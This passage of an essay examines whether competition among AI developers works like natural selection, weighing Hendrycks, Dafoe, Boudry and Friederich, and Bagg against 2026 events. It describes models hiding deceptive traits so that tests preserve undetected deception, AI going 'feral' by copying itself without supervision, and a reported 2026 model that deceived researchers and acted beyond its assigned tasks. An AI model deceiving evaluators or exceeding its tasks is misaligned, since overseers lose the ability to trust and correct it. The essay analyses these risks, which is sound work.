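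He also points out that developers have already given up some safety for performance. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas today's models learn in ways that their developers don't fully understand. This history shows that competition can make AI systems harder to inspect, but it is much weaker evidence that they are becoming selfish.

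### What the word "selection" suggests

Lewontin's conditions do not imply that developers who hold back will disappear, that nobody foresees the result, or that nobody can choose a different one, though readers often take "selection" to mean all three.

In Hendrycks's main scenario, companies and countries that resist handing decisions to AI "will simply be outcompeted". The evidence so far doesn't support this. Inflection's exit had no obvious connection with caution, and Anthropic kept growing after the Pentagon excluded it. But a company can survive and still abandon its restraint, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to halt unsafe training, and counting closed companies wouldn't reveal that change.

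People can also foresee a bad result and still bring it about. Hendrycks imagines leaders who expect a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they make them more autonomous, but who are certain to lose the war if only the enemy does so. They may take the risk. Both sides could work out in advance that if they both take it, and the risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one side loses control, and neither gains the advantage it wanted.

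Whether people can choose a different result depends on how many of them have to choose it, and for how long. Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is fixed. He argues that competitive pressure will be strongest if AI systems adapt quickly, vary widely and face intense competition, and he urges companies and countries to cooperate to reduce that pressure.

### One developer for a year, ten for a decade

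In 2015 Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. He argued that economic and military competition limits which technologies and social arrangements can last, because groups that do without the useful ones fall behind. He offered this as a foundation for technological determinism, the view that technology develops partly by its own logic and shapes society. Constructivists, who criticize this view, point out that people argue over every technology and influence what it becomes.

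Dafoe thought that both sides could be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one laboratory for five years will see people making choices, while one who compares many societies over centuries may find that few such choices made a lasting difference.

Suppose ten developers could each gain an advantage by dropping a safeguard, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all ten keep it is about 60% over one year and less than 1% over ten. If the others have to follow as soon as one drops it, the safeguard will almost certainly be lost within a decade, even though any particular developer is unlikely to be the first to drop it in a given year.

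This calculation assumes that the developers decide independently, which would not be true if the same law were enforced on all of them. It also assumes that dropping the safeguard brings an advantage. Dafoe's mechanism applies only where competition is intense and the practice affects wealth or military strength. Governments should therefore have more freedom to decide, for example, whether children may use chatbots at school than whether their armies use AI.

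Competition can impose such limits by removing those who resist, leading them to copy successful rivals, or making them act on what they foresee. Dafoe's argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how much each contributes. The evidence on state death suggests that removal mattered more before 1945 than it has since. Among governments competing over AI, removal has contributed nothing so far, which leaves copying and foresight.

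If foresight drives most of the competition over AI, the pressure to compete depends on what leaders believe. A government that overestimates what a rival's AI will be able to do may race just as hard as one that judges it correctly. Losing a war can show a government that it misjudged its rivals, but a government that builds too many data centres out of fear may never find out that the fear was exaggerated.

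### Wolves, dogs and AI models

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2024), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet many breeds became docile because breeders often killed dogs that attacked people or prevented them from breeding. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AI, but his prediction that AI will be selfish relies on the narrower one, in which nobody does the selecting.

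Boudry and Friederich treat natural selection as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. AI development is far from the typical biological case because engineers redesign systems in large steps, companies borrow from one another, and people decide which systems to release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich call such systems domesticated because people control their reproduction. Domestication doesn't make them safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could choose the AI systems that are best at killing.

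Boudry and Friederich think that copying between companies makes the process less Darwinian, whereas Hendrycks counts it as one of the ways traits persist. The disagreement is partly about words, but copying also has practical effects. A company can copy a rival's abilities and its safeguards separately, so copying can spread either caution or recklessness, depending on what the copiers want.

Hendrycks had anticipated the objection about breeding. He argued that the distinction between natural and artificial selection makes little difference, because people who choose AI systems under competitive pressure mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. Even if some developers reject selfish systems, others can build such systems and outcompete them.

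Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies and countries competed. Competition can eliminate careless firms as well as cautious ones, since airlines that neglect safety can lose customers and face lawsuits. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

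The comparison with AI is imperfect, however. Airline passengers pay for safety partly because they would be on the plane if it crashed. A dangerous AI system may harm people who never bought it, so customers have less reason to pay for safety, which then depends more on regulation and liability. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are obscure. They reply that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But they also mention that this sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, which shows that careful selection can still produce unwanted results.

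Another objection is that a model might understand how people are selecting it and hide its bad traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that a model would hide its motives only if it were already selfish, so the argument risks assuming its conclusion. But training might produce a little deception by accident, and tests could then preserve the kind they fail to detect. Suppose 10 of 100 versions of a model are deceptive, and tests catch eight of them. Removing those eight cuts the deceptive share from 10% to about 2%, but the two that remain are the ones the tests missed. If developers build the next generation from versions that passed, deception could become harder to detect even as it becomes rarer. Whether it accumulates depends on how fast the tests improve. Boudry and Friederich say they know of no compelling reason to expect deception to accumulate over many generations without developers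 responding.

They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls it strange that people neglect this route to dangerous AI, because natural selection is already known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. He thinks the more common argument, that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself to reach its goals, rests on contested assumptions.

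### Does the label help?

Even if competition over AI is a case of natural selection, calling it one may not teach us much. In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* (2017), Bagg grants for the sake of argument that every social practice worth studying is an adaptation in Darwin's sense, but argues that social scientists should still work much as they already do.

Asking what a trait is for helps biologists because the possible answers are limited. Most features of an animal's behaviour help it find food, avoid predators or reproduce, and biologists can often test their guesses by experiment. A social practice can spread for many more reasons. It may make its users richer or more prestigious, or it may already be common. Researchers can rarely run experiments to separate these causes. They also tend to know the possible explanations already, because they live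 among the practices they study.

Bagg's example is a machine that makes goods more cheaply. Investors fund the firms that use it, and other firms buy it too. Everyone involved already knows why the machine is spreading, so calling it an adaptation adds little. The same is true of many practices in AI. For example, calling distillation an adaptation doesn't show how much of a Chinese model's progress came from distillation.

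Bagg does think that a Darwinian view offers lessons about politics. A practice can spread without benefiting society, or even the people who adopt it. Persuading some people to give up a harmful practice will not stop it if others can still gain from it. He suggests that Ming China may have chosen to give up overseas expansion, but other states went on to use advanced weapons and strong central governments for conquest. Bagg concludes that people who want to prevent a harmful practice should change the conditions that make it advantageous. Moral persuasion may be a necessary part of that, but it is rarely enough.

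### Holding back in 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been releasing models quickly, with GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more the week before. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the new model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it reportedly tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

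The episode supports both sides of the argument about domestication. OpenAI built a deceptive model without trying to, as Hendrycks would expect. The company then noticed the trait and rejected the model, much as a breeder would reject a dog that bites. Nobody outside the company can tell how many unwanted traits its tests have missed.

It is also hard to know how much OpenAI gave up. A model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so the cautious decision may also have made commercial sense. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap lasted only weeks.

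On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In November, Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

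Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can pay for assessments and evaluators more easily than a small one. If the rules drove small developers out of business, they would be a form of deliberate elimination. But a company can benefit from a rule that also makes the public safer, so we can't judge the plan by the leaders' self-interest alone.

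If competitive pressure were always irresistible, no developer could hold back a finished model that promised an advantage and stay in the race. OpenAI did both, so the pressure is not always irresistible, but this one case doesn't show how often developers could do the same, or for how long. The letter and Amodei's plan are weaker evidence of freedom to choose, because asking for restraint is much easier than practising it. They even suggest that the pressure is strong, since a company that could slow down alone without losing much would have less need for a law that also slows its rivals.

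A company that adopted the proposed 90-day wait on its own could lose most of its three-month lead over the best open-weight model, and rivals with closed models may be less than three months behind. It would lose less if its followers relied on copying, because they would soon run out of new things to copy, and more if they could make the next advances themselves. An American law could impose the same wait on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not on Moonshot in China.
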